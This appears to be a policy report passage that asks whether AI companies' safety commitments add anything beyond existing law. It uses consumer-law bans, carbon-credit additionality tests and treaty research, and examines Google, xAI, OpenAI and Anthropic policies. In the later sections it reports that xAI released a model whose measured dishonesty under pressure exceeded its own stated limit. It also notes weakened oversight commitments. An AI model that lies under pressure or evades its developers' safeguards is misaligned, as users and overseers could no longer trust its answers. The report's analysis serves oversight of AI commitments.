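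| Active Super | It had ruled out gambling, coal mining, oil tar sands and, after the invasion of Ukraine, Russian companies | It held such investments, some directly and some through pooled funds | A$10.5 million (2025) |

The research behind Vanguard's screen did not cover many of the organizations whose bonds Vanguard bought. An AI company could make the same mistake by announcing that it blocks a forbidden use while running its detection software on only some of its products. Even if the ban were well written and went far beyond the law, customers using the other products could ignore it without the company noticing.

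Active Super argued that people would distinguish between owning a company's shares and investing in a pooled fund that owned them. The judge did not think an ordinary reader would. This matters for AI companies because many customers get their models through a cloud provider or another company's software. If an AI company advertises that nobody may use its models for weapons design, ordinary readers will probably assume the ban covers these customers too.

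In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought two cases in March 2024 over false claims about the use of AI, known as "AI washing". Delphia, an investment adviser, had advertised that it used machine learning and its clients' data to predict which companies would do well. The SEC found that Delphia lacked the capabilities it claimed, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

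The two SEC cases show that a company advertising AI must follow the ordinary rules against false advertising, and that US deception law can likewise apply to broken AI promises. Neither case involved a safety commitment or a legal requirement presented as a merit. A company accused of restating the law could truthfully reply that it kept its word, which is why the EU needed separate bans on advertising legal compliance as a merit.

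### Conditions for promising future performance

AI companies often promise future measures, such as strengthening their security before they build more capable models. Nobody can check yet whether they will keep these promises. The EU faced the same problem with companies that advertise climate neutrality by some distant date, and *Directive (EU) 2024/825* sets conditions for making such claims to consumers.

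A company that advertises its future environmental performance must make clear, objective, public and verifiable commitments. It must set them out in a detailed and realistic plan that includes measurable targets, deadlines and allocated resources, such as a budget. An independent expert must regularly check the company's progress, and consumers must have access to the findings. According to the preamble, the expert should have experience in environmental issues and no conflicts of interest.

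The European Commission says private auditors and consultancies can do the checking. The directive doesn't define "regularly", but the Commission suggests a review every year or two, with extra checks if circumstances change significantly. It also says the company can put its plan and the expert's findings on its website and direct customers there with a QR code on the package. These claims are not on the blacklist, so authorities must assess them case by case.

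These conditions apply to AI companies' environmental claims. For example, a company that tells European consumers its chatbot will be carbon neutral by 2030 needs a plan and an independent expert to check it. The conditions do not apply to promises about AI safety, but they are a useful checklist for assessing such promises.

Suppose an AI company promises that "by the end of 2028, our most capable models will be secure against theft." The promise has a deadline but no measurable target, because it doesn't specify which attackers the models must withstand. If the company followed the EU's conditions, it would have to name them, perhaps as a well-funded criminal group with six months to try. It would also set interim targets, commit a security budget, hire outside testers to attempt the theft, and publish their findings, perhaps without details that would help a thief.

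Realism would be the hardest condition for many AI commitments to meet. A company can plan to replace gas boilers with heat pumps because heat pumps exist. But if an AI company promises to make future models safe with methods nobody has invented, it can't show that its plan will work, even with a budget and timetable. It could more credibly promise not to release those models until the methods exist, because it already knows how to withhold a release.

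The directive sets conditions for advertising a target, which make the promise easier to check, but it doesn't create a separate duty to reach the target. A company with a realistic plan and honest published reviews could miss its 2030 goal without breaking this rule, although the reviews would have shown customers that it was falling behind. It could also drop the claim from its advertising and abandon the goal.

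### Could the EU ban apply to AI marketing?

The directive does not mention AI, so applying point 10a to AI requires interpretation. Nothing in the text of point 10a limits it to environmental requirements, though an AI company could argue for a narrower reading because lawmakers adopted the ban as part of a package against greenwashing. The Commission also describes the 2005 directive as covering every sector, including services.

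The clearest case would involve a practice that the EU forbids for all AI systems. For example, the EU's 2024 AI Act prohibits selling or using an AI system that exploits a person's age or disability to distort their behavior in a way that causes significant harm. Suppose a company advertises a chatbot to European consumers with the line, "Unlike other assistants, ours will never exploit your disability to push you into a harmful decision." This is very close to advertising the absence of a banned chemical. A promise that the chatbot would never use emotional appeals to keep people talking would probably go beyond the law in many situations, and point 10a would not stop the company from advertising the difference.

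Other cases depend on how a court defines the product category. The AI Act imposes extra duties, including risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents, on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. If the category is "chatbots", some competing products run on smaller models that these duties don't cover, so a company under these duties could rely on the fish exception and advertise that it meets them. If the category is "chatbots built on the most capable models", every competitor's model comes from a developer under the same duties, and the advertisement could be unlawful. The directive gives no method for choosing between these categories.

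A plain statement such as "This product complies with the AI Act" is harder to judge. The German court's test for point 10, which a court might borrow for point 10a, is whether consumers think the company is volunteering something that competitors don't offer. The statement probably doesn't give that impression on a page of legal information. It would be riskier in a list headed "Why choose us?", since the printer shop got into trouble for something similar. Adding "as the law requires of every product of this kind" would remove most of the risk.

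A stricter rule could apply to logos. Since September 2026, traders in the EU may not display a "sustainability label" unless a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme with independent monitoring. The definition covers voluntary marks that promote a product by its social characteristics, which, under the preamble to *Directive (EU) 2024/825*, can include respect for human rights and ethical commitments. A company that put its own "Responsible AI" badge on a consumer app might therefore need outside certification, depending largely on how consumers understood the badge. The Commission has similarly said that whether a "vegan" label counts depends on the context.

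British consumers have less protection against this kind of advertising. The 32 practices in *Unfair commercial practices* include presenting consumers' legal rights as a special offer, but nothing equivalent to point 10a. When an AI company advertises in Britain that it meets a requirement that applies to all its competitors, an authority can act only if the claim is misleading under the more general rules.

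### Contracts, policy papers and investor reports

These bans do not cover most of the documents in which AI companies make safety commitments, because those documents are not written for consumers. The European Commission says the directive covers only what businesses do toward consumers. Other EU rules apply to misleading advertising between businesses, although member states may extend the consumer rules to protect businesses too. An AI company's contract to supply a bank is therefore normally outside the blacklist, even if half of its safety clauses restate the law.

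The Commission also considers corporate sustainability reports to be outside the rules in most cases, since they are often mandatory and companies write them for investors. The same reasoning would usually exclude an AI company's annual report. Policy papers are probably excluded too, though the Commission has not addressed them. The directive applies only to practices directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers, and a company that sends lawmakers a paper on how it prevents misuse is trying to influence legislation.

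A company can bring a statement under consumer law by reusing it in advertising to consumers. The Commission gives the example of information from a sustainability report that later appears in such advertising. Similarly, if an AI company publishes a safety framework for regulators and then quotes it in an advertisement for its phone app, consumer law would cover the advertisement, even though it might not cover the framework itself.

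Suppliers can also be responsible for claims that reach consumers through another business. British guidance gives the example of a clothing manufacturer that tells retailers how much recycled material its waterproofs contain. The retailers market themselves to the public as eco-friendly, so the manufacturer has to make sure its figures are accurate, even though it never sells to consumers. A company that sells mattresses to hotels has no such duty if nobody makes claims about the mattresses to guests. An AI developer would be in the clothing manufacturer's position if it supplied a safety claim for a children's homework app to use in its advertising. It would be more like the mattress company if it supplied a model for a bank's internal paperwork and the bank's customers never heard about the model.

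## Comparing a commitment with the law, clause by clause

Nobody can tell whether a company is taking credit for obeying the law without first working out what the law requires of it. For an AI company's commitment, it is easiest to go through the text one clause at a time, since the same policy can contain both restatements and real additions. The comparison has four steps:

1. Fix the date, the place and the party whose conduct the clause limits.
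2. List the conduct the clause covers, in enough detail for a lawyer to say whether each item is legal.
3. Mark everything on the list that is already unlawful for that party.
4. Name one lawful act that the clause would stop. If the clause requires something instead of forbidding it, name one thing the party could otherwise lawfully have left undone.

If nobody can name such an act, the wording is a restatement.

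Suppose that in July 2026 a sheriff's office promises its AI supplier, "We will not use the model on phone-location data without a judge's approval." What this adds depends on the state:

| Conduct without a judge's approval | In Montana | In a state with no law on buying location data |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding a suspect's location history from a technology company | Generally unlawful | Generally unlawful |
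| Buying location data from a broker | Unlawful | No statute forbids it |
| Using location data that a missing hiker's family hands over | Lawful | Lawful |

The promise covers all three kinds of conduct. In the state with no law on purchases, it clearly adds to the law because it stops the office from tracking people with brokers' data. In Montana, it stops only one lawful act on the list, which is searching for the hiker before a judge has approved. It therefore adds to the law there too, although the addition might do more harm than good.

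The items on the list have to be concrete. "Mass surveillance" is too vague to mark as lawful or unlawful, but a lawyer could look up whether the law allows "using brokers' data to identify everyone who attended a protest". The lawful act should also matter for safety and be something the party might really do.

A frozen baseline fails this test on the day of signing, so anyone assessing one should repeat the fourth step assuming that lawmakers have relaxed the rule. The test also doesn't count monitoring and penalties, which can make people break the law less often without forbidding anything new.

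### Scoring how much a clause adds

A graded score can take monitoring and penalties into account. No court or standards body uses the following formula, which is only an illustration:

> Added constraint = the sum, over all types of conduct, of weight × (chance of prevention with the commitment − chance of prevention with the law alone)

The weight reflects how much harm a type of conduct would do if nobody prevented it, taking into account how often people would attempt it. Conduct counts as prevented whether people decide against it or someone else stops them.

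Consider a government agency that might do two things. It might demand phone-location histories without a warrant, which is illegal and has a weight of 10, or it might track people with data bought from brokers, which is legal and has a weight of 6. The law alone prevents 70 percent of the illegal demands and none of the tracking with bought data. These numbers are invented, as are the three clauses the agency might sign:

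- *Bare restatement:* "The agency will obey surveillance law."
- *Monitored restatement:* "The agency will obey surveillance law. The company will monitor its use of the model and may end service after a violation."
- *Waivable ban:* "The agency will not track people with bought location data unless its director approves."

| | Illegal demands prevented | Tracking with bought data prevented | Added constraint |
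|---|---|---|---|
| Law alone | 70% | 0% | |
| Bare restatement | 70% | 0% | 0 |
| Monitored restatement | 90% | 0% | 10 × 0.20 = 2.0 |
| Waivable ban | 70% | 15% | 6 × 0.15 = 0.9 |

Only the waivable ban passes the four-step test, because it stops officers from tracking people without their director's approval even when the tracking is lawful. But the monitored restatement scores more than twice as high. Under the ban, 85 percent of the tracking still goes ahead because the director approves most requests, while the company's monitoring under the restatement prevents two-thirds of the illegal demands that the law alone would not have stopped.

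Different numbers could reverse the ranking. The ban would score higher than the monitored restatement if the director refused more requests, so that the ban prevented over a third of the tracking, or if tracking with bought data had a weight above about 13. Someone who thinks the company would detect almost nothing might replace the 90 percent with 72 percent, which would cut the monitored restatement's score to 0.2. The formula can't settle such disagreements, but people can use it to see whether they disagree about the harm, the monitoring or the director.

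A clause can also make some conduct more common. If officers who couldn't use bought data turned to illegal demands instead, and the share prevented fell from 70 to 65 percent, the waivable ban would lose 0.5 and end at 0.4.

### The law, or what the company would have done anyway

An AI company's behavior depends on its habits, reputation and commercial plans as well as on laws and promises. Suppose a company has never sold to arms manufacturers, sees no profit in it, and promises never to do so. The promise goes well beyond the law, which allows sales to licensed arms manufacturers, but it may not change what the company would have done anyway.

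Carbon-credit standards use both baselines. Verra's *VCS Standard*, the rulebook of a large crediting program, requires projects to show "regulatory surplus", meaning the law doesn't already mandate the activity. It also requires that the project would not have happened without money from carbon credits. The FTC's landfill example, in section 260.5 of the Green Guides, uses only the legal baseline.

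The United Nations applies a similar pair of requirements to the carbon market under the Paris Agreement. UNFCCC's *Demonstration of additionality in mechanism methodologies*, in force since May 2026, also counts laws that require an activity indirectly by ruling out the alternatives. Laws can also indirectly require what an AI commitment promises. If the law forbids a hospital to send patient records abroad, a cloud provider that promises to keep the hospital's records on domestic servers is restating the law, even if no statute mentions servers.

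To find out what would have happened anyway, the UN standard normally requires an analysis of whether the project would pay for itself without credits. It then requires a check on whether the technology is already common. Both tests can be applied to AI companies' promises. If a company gives up a profitable contract to keep a promise, the promise has probably changed its conduct. A promise to encrypt customers' files has probably changed little if competitors that made no such promise encrypt them too.

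Comparing a promise with the law is easier than comparing it with what the company would have done anyway, because the public can read most laws but few business plans. A company could also exaggerate its promise by pretending that it had been about to do something dangerous. Legislators have another reason to compare the promise with the law, since they need to know what a company could do if its habits changed. But what the company would have done anyway matters more to an employee or customer deciding how much credit it deserves for the promise.

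### Laws that nobody enforces

Some laws prevent very little because nobody enforces them, and Verra treats these differently in rich and poor countries. In high-income countries, a project fails the regulatory-surplus test if any law mandates it. Elsewhere, only a "systematically enforced" law counts, and a project claiming that a law isn't enforced this way needs authoritative, up-to-date evidence. If the authorities routinely ignore violations, a landfill in a poorer country could therefore pass this test for capturing methane that the law requires it to capture, but a landfill in the United States could not.

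The strict rule prevents people from earning money by obeying a law that they and their neighbors had been ignoring, and it avoids giving governments a reason to leave their laws unenforced. The argument for the lenient rule is that a landfill that starts capturing its methane cuts emissions whether or not an ignored law already required it to.

For AI commitments, the strict rule is better for classifying the wording. A promise to obey a neglected privacy law is still a promise to obey the law, and readers should know that. The graded score can account for weak enforcement. Suppose some conduct has a weight of 10 and the law alone prevents only 10 percent of it. If a company's monitoring raised that to 60 percent, the restatement would score 5, more than any clause in the table.

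Verra also requires projects to repeat the regulatory-surplus test when they renew their crediting period, using the laws in force at that time. Many industrial projects do this every five years. AI commitments need more frequent checks because new statutes are already turning some voluntary pledges into legal duties.

### Keeping promises that ask for little

A company can keep all its promises by promising only what it already planned to do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument about treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They argued that states choose which treaties to sign, and that most treaties require only "modest departures" from what the states would have done anyway. They were replying to scholars who had found that states generally comply with their treaties although hardly anyone punishes violations, and who had concluded that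 enforcement matters little.

They compared this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that kept its music budget, counts the mistakes, and finds about the same number in both. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

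Downs and colleagues define a treaty's *depth of cooperation* as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, some famous treaties look shallow. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals associated with the Montreal Protocol came before states had ratified it.

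Their model of a trade agreement shows why shallow treaties need little enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, and each can gain by cheating on an agreed cut. The threat of two periods of retaliation deters cheating on a 5 percent cut. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits, so even a threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the payoffs the model assumes.

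Some arms treaties from the end of the Cold War seem to count against this argument, because they required deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that such treaties exist, but suggest that they may have changed less than they appear to have, since the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was collapsing. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty.

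Downs and colleagues suggest two rough ways to estimate what a party would have done without an agreement, from the situation at signing or from the trend before signing. The two can give very different answers for an AI company. Suppose a company tested its last three models for eight, six and four weeks, and now promises to test every future model for at least four. The promise adds nothing to the company's current practice, but it adds two weeks to the next test if the trend would have cut that test to two weeks.

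This is also the best reason to think that a promise to continue current practice has value. A new chief executive or a competitor that releases models faster could lead the company to shorten its tests. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of that happening within five years without the promise, and that the promise would prevent it in half of those cases. The promise would then raise the chance that four-week testing survives from 60 to 80 percent, even though it changes nothing on the first day. But the benefit could shrink almost to nothing if the company can delete the promise as soon as keeping it becomes expensive.

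### Google's AI principles

Google made a promise of this kind in June 2018, when it published AI principles that listed four kinds of technology it would not design or deploy. It deleted the promise in 2025. The list limited Google's own conduct, so it should be compared with the laws that apply to Google.

| What Google ruled out in 2018 | A lawful act it would have stopped |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | Hard to name, because Google would still go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks |
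| Weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to injure people | Building a missile guidance system for the US military |
| Surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms" | Possibly some surveillance that national law allows, but Google did not say which norms it meant |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | Building software to find peaceful critics for a government whose own laws let it jail them |

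The weapons ban is the clearest addition to the law. The promise about international law is harder to classify. It adds little when the customer is a military already bound by the laws of war. But much of international law binds states and not companies, so Google gave up some work that local law would have allowed.

The principles may also have had effects beyond their wording. Google had been working on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyze drone footage. According to a 2018 article on techyes, a Google representative said the company would probably not have joined if the principles had already been in place. The representative considered the work "non-offensive", so the principles might have permitted it, but thought it was uncomfortably close to offensive work.

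Google removed all four items on February 4, 2025, as the digital-rights group EFF pointed out. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that this came weeks after Google's chief executive attended Donald Trump's inauguration. In *Responsible AI*, a post published with the change, Google cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. It added that it still had terms of use with "prohibitions like illegal use of our services", but this one example only restates existing law.

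International law still appears in the new text, but in a weaker role. Google's *AI Principles* now promise "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and ways of gathering feedback, all meant to serve users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights. Google has replaced a ban on a type of product with a promise to follow a process that has several aims. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". It is difficult to name a lawful product that the new wording would stop Google from building.

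Five months later, Google signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on documents the outlet sued to obtain, reports that Google and three competitors agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The 2018 principles might not have prevented the contract, because they expressly allowed military work such as cybersecurity and training, and Google could have argued that a general-purpose model isn't mainly meant to injure anyone.

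In April 2026, Google reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. The agreement covers "any lawful government purpose", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026). A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post described a clause saying the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. But the agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, so Google could not block a lawful mass surveillance program, even though the program might go against that clause. Reuters could not verify these terms.

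More than 600 employees sent a letter of protest. A Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company remained committed to the "consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on May 1 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for its classified networks.

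In a report on its responsible-AI work, Google (2026) wrote that its principles continued to guide it, and acknowledged having updated them the year before. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, describes fighting the Pentagon deal from inside the company, and recalls that its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, insisted that the principles "haven't changed". They have changed since 2018, but he may be right about the period since February 2025. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, found the 2025 wording on human oversight still in place in September 2026.

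Google's weapons ban lasted less than seven years. It may have kept the company out of some lawful military work, but it didn't stop Google from changing its policy. Because the ban was public, employees and journalists could see exactly what Google had removed. That would have been much harder if the company had only been avoiding weapons work out of habit.

### When the comparison gives no clear answer

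The third step requires knowing what the law forbids, but parts of surveillance law are in dispute. One solution is to repeat the comparison for each possible court ruling. Take a firm ban on tracking people with bought location data, again with a weight of 6, and suppose it would prevent 80 percent of the tracking. If the tracking is legal and the law prevents none of it, the ban scores 4.8. If a court finds it illegal and the law alone then prevents 70 percent, the ban scores only 0.6. Someone who sees a 40 percent chance of that ruling would score the ban at about 3.1 on average.

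Secret interpretations of the law are harder to account for than openly disputed ones, because outsiders don't know there is anything to dispute. The US government collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a reading of the Patriot Act that it kept secret until 2013. A federal appeals court rejected that reading in 2015. An outsider who examined a contractual ban on bulk collection in 2012 might have assumed the practice was already illegal and dismissed the ban as a restatement of the law. But the ban would have prohibited something the government considered lawful and was already doing.

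A clause that names the prohibited conduct is safer than one that refers to the law. "No unlawful collection" could end up permitting whatever the government's lawyers secretly conclude is legal, whereas "no bulk collection of phone records" means the same thing regardless of their conclusions.

Sometimes the contract is secret. The government heavily redacted many of the documents that The Intercept obtained, including descriptions of work that the Pentagon had added to the original contracts. Outsiders can't complete even the second step if they don't know what a supplier has agreed to do. They should record the result as unknown, because a hidden clause might go well beyond the law or add nothing.

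A usage policy may apply in dozens of countries, and how much it adds to the law can differ between them. A worldwide ban on exploiting people's disabilities to distort their behavior would largely restate the law in the EU, where the AI Act already prohibits harmful forms of this, but it could go well beyond the law elsewhere. Readers can repeat the comparison for each country where the company has many users. Verra, which sets standards for carbon credits, similarly requires projects that span several countries to report their results for each one. Readers also need to decide whose law applies when the user, the company and its servers are in different places.

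In some countries, the law may require what a commitment forbids. Suppose a company promises never to give the police a user's conversations without a court order, and then enters a country where the police can demand them without one. In theory, the promise adds more to the law there than anywhere else, but the company can keep it only by breaking the local law, leaving the country, or not storing the conversations.

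## Wording, thresholds and the right to change the promise

A clause can promise much more than the law requires and still not constrain the company if its wording lets the company decide whether it applies. The extreme case is an illusory promise, which leaves the company free to do anything. Most AI policies require more than that, but outsiders often can't tell whether the company has kept its promises.

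### Five ways to empty a clause

At least five kinds of wording cause this problem, and AI companies' 2026 policies contain all of them. A company could fix each one with a sentence that lets an outsider tell whether the company has broken its promise. The five rewrites here are illustrations, with invented numbers.

The simplest device is to leave a key term undefined. Google's safety framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but that phrase doesn't specify how big an increase has to be. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that it scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had managed 31.1 percent. When the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked about new evaluations,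 a Google spokesperson first replied that the existing ones applied, and later that the company had done additional ones. A clearer promise would be:

> Google will publish new safety evaluations before releasing any update that scores at least ten percentage points higher than the last evaluated model on any of these five tests.

Other clauses depend on what the user intends. xAI (2026), Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, describes its most basic safeguard as training them to decline requests "showing clear intent to engage in criminal or dual-use activity". A poisoner who claims to be writing a novel shows no such intent. If Grok gives him a recipe, xAI can reply that its safeguard never covered the request. (OpenAI's Pentagon contract has a similar qualifier, "intentionally".) The rewrite names what the model must not produce:

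> xAI's models will not give instructions for making any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whatever reason the user gives.

A company might promise that its model will refuse to help anyone make nerve agents, whatever their intent. Anyone could test that promise by asking, although the company would rightly hesitate to publish an attempt that got an answer. Some honest chemists would also be refused. The company might still consider intent for questions about locks, as for most subjects, since a locksmith and a burglar can ask the same question.

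Words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" are harmless or empty depending on who applies them. Negligence law requires reasonable care, but a judge or jury decides what was reasonable after hearing both sides. When xAI promises to take "appropriate measures" to keep a model's risks "acceptable", xAI does the deciding. Its framework refers to acceptance criteria and risk tiers without giving figures for them. It could instead promise:

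> xAI will not release a model until the outside laboratory named here has published a test showing that the model answers fewer than 5 percent of a fixed set of dangerous biology and chemistry questions.

xAI used to have a limit like this. Its 2025 frameworks set a maximum answer rate of 1 in 20 on restricted questions, but the test was internal, so outsiders had to take the company's word for the result. The June 2026 version leaves the figure out.

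A promise can also be demanding but apply to almost nothing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, requires outside experts to review its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. But version 3.0, from February 2026, made this review mandatory only if a report both covered a "highly capable" model and was "significantly redacted". A model counted as highly capable if Anthropic concluded that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that none of its models yet required a review, though it was running trials. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, the power to request one. A broader clause would be:

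> At least one outside reviewer will receive every Risk Report with minimal redactions, and Anthropic will publish the review within 60 days of the report.

If day 61 arrived without a review, everyone would know that Anthropic had broken its promise.

The last device is a right to change or waive the rule. After listing its safeguards, xAI adds that it "may change its approach from that listed above" to make additional improvements. Since xAI also decides what counts as an improvement, it could remove any of them. It could keep its flexibility and still give outsiders something to check:

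> xAI will announce any change to this framework 90 days before it takes effect. If it exempts a model from a rule, it will publish the exemption and the reasons before releasing the model.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Vague wording makes a commitment hard to apply, even for people trying hard to do so. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed the *Voluntary AI Commitments*, eight promises arranged by the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the companies had kept them. The text gave no criteria for deciding when a company had done enough, so the researchers split it into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the commitments, and scored every company on all 30.

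A company got a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 items and agreed on 363 of them, or 76 percent. The whole team then settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues consider the agreement substantial but name the ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement.

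| Commitment | Main promises | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limitations and safety evaluations | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Advance safety research and privacy, protect children | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | Exchange information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
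| Testing | Have staff and outside experts probe models for dangers | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about AI | 3 | 35% |
| Reports from outsiders | Reward people who find and report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | Protect the files that make up a trained model from theft | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The companies scored an average of 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (both 67). IBM scored 53, Nvidia and Salesforce 50, Cohere 43, and Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI 37. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13. The paper gives two figures each for Scale AI (37 and 40) and Palantir (37 and 47). Palantir's score for weight security is zero in the text but full marks in the charts, which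 also explains the two averages in the last row of the table.

The promise on societal risks was the vaguest. Companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, among other things. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct contradicted it, because the text contained no stricter standard. They question whether such high-level commitments are meaningful.

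Scope partly explains the highest average. Only eight of the sixteen companies made models that produce audio or images, and the others generally got full credit for marking AI content because they had none to mark. Scope was an even bigger problem in the original text of July 2023, which covered only models more powerful than any then released. A company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could have kept its promises about new models without doing anything. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

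The White House also created no way to monitor the companies, and the promise on public reporting was the only one that required them to publish anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as sufficient evidence, fit each company's business, and require public reports, perhaps six months after signing. These reports should help show whether companies did anything they would not have done without the commitments.

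The companies' scores can't show whether the commitments changed their practices. All sixteen companies published their models' abilities, but they already had a commercial reason to do so. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed in September 2023, and the researchers suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the companies with the best scores may have changed the least, much as Downs and colleagues argued about states and their treaties.

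A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. A company might guard its model weights well but publish nothing about how it does so, because a detailed description could help thieves. A company earns a point just by publishing adequate evidence, so an excellent testing program and a barely adequate one score the same.

### A precise limit that didn't stop a release

Precise wording would have made those 480 judgments easier, but a company can set a precise limit and still exceed it. On August 20, 2025, xAI (2025) published a risk management framework under which a model was acceptable for deployment only if its dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on MASK. This test compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The limit was clear but lax, since a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass.

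Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for a programming model the company was releasing.

Gallagher writes that xAI defended the release by saying that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. But the model card never mentions the threshold. In it, xAI wrote only that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns", since it built the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Elsewhere in the card, xAI said it ran the tests because people could use the model for general chat. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* noted that the company had not directly admitted to violating its framework. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control may be greater with coding models, because they take actions instead of just answering questions.

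The framework made no exception for coding models, but its section on deployment decisions contained a better defense: the benefits of a release might outweigh "the risks identified by a particular benchmark". On a generous reading, xAI could release a model with any benchmark score without breaking its rules.

The limit also didn't specify how to run the test. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalog page for another xAI model, gives a dishonesty rate of 47 percent when the model reasons before answering and 63 percent when it doesn't, so the model passes only when it reasons first. To close these gaps, xAI would have had to apply the limit to every model it offered, in every mode, and either delete the sentence about benefits or commit to publishing each exception.

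When xAI (2025) revised its framework in December, it kept its numerical limit on dishonesty. The June 2026 version has no such limit. If xAI released another model that scored 71.9 percent, critics could still call the model dishonest, but they could no longer cite a number that the company had promised to stay below.

A company can also dispute what its own rule means. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity ability. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. But no independent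 body could settle the question beforehand, so OpenAI released the model under its own reading of the rule.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic acted more openly, rewriting its best-known promise before the promise required it to stop anything. In its original 2023 framework, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Many readers took this as a firm commitment.

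Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, widened this exception considerably with a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

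Version 3.0 removed the general promise and tied delays to what competitors do. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model as needed in two situations:

- *Anthropic has a clear lead.* If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that its lead is significant.
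- *All its serious competitors are careful.* If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if even one competitor is close behind and careless. That may well be the most likely situation, and it is the one in which people worried about a race would most want somebody to slow down. Anthropic made clear in an April amendment that it may still choose to pause. Outsiders would struggle to prove a breach even in the two situations the promises cover, because Anthropic judges whether the evidence is clear and whether its lead is significant.

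Anthropic's (2026) main argument for the change was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said that its tests had not shown as clearly as it expected when a model became dangerous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests cannot show that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections planned for later models, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

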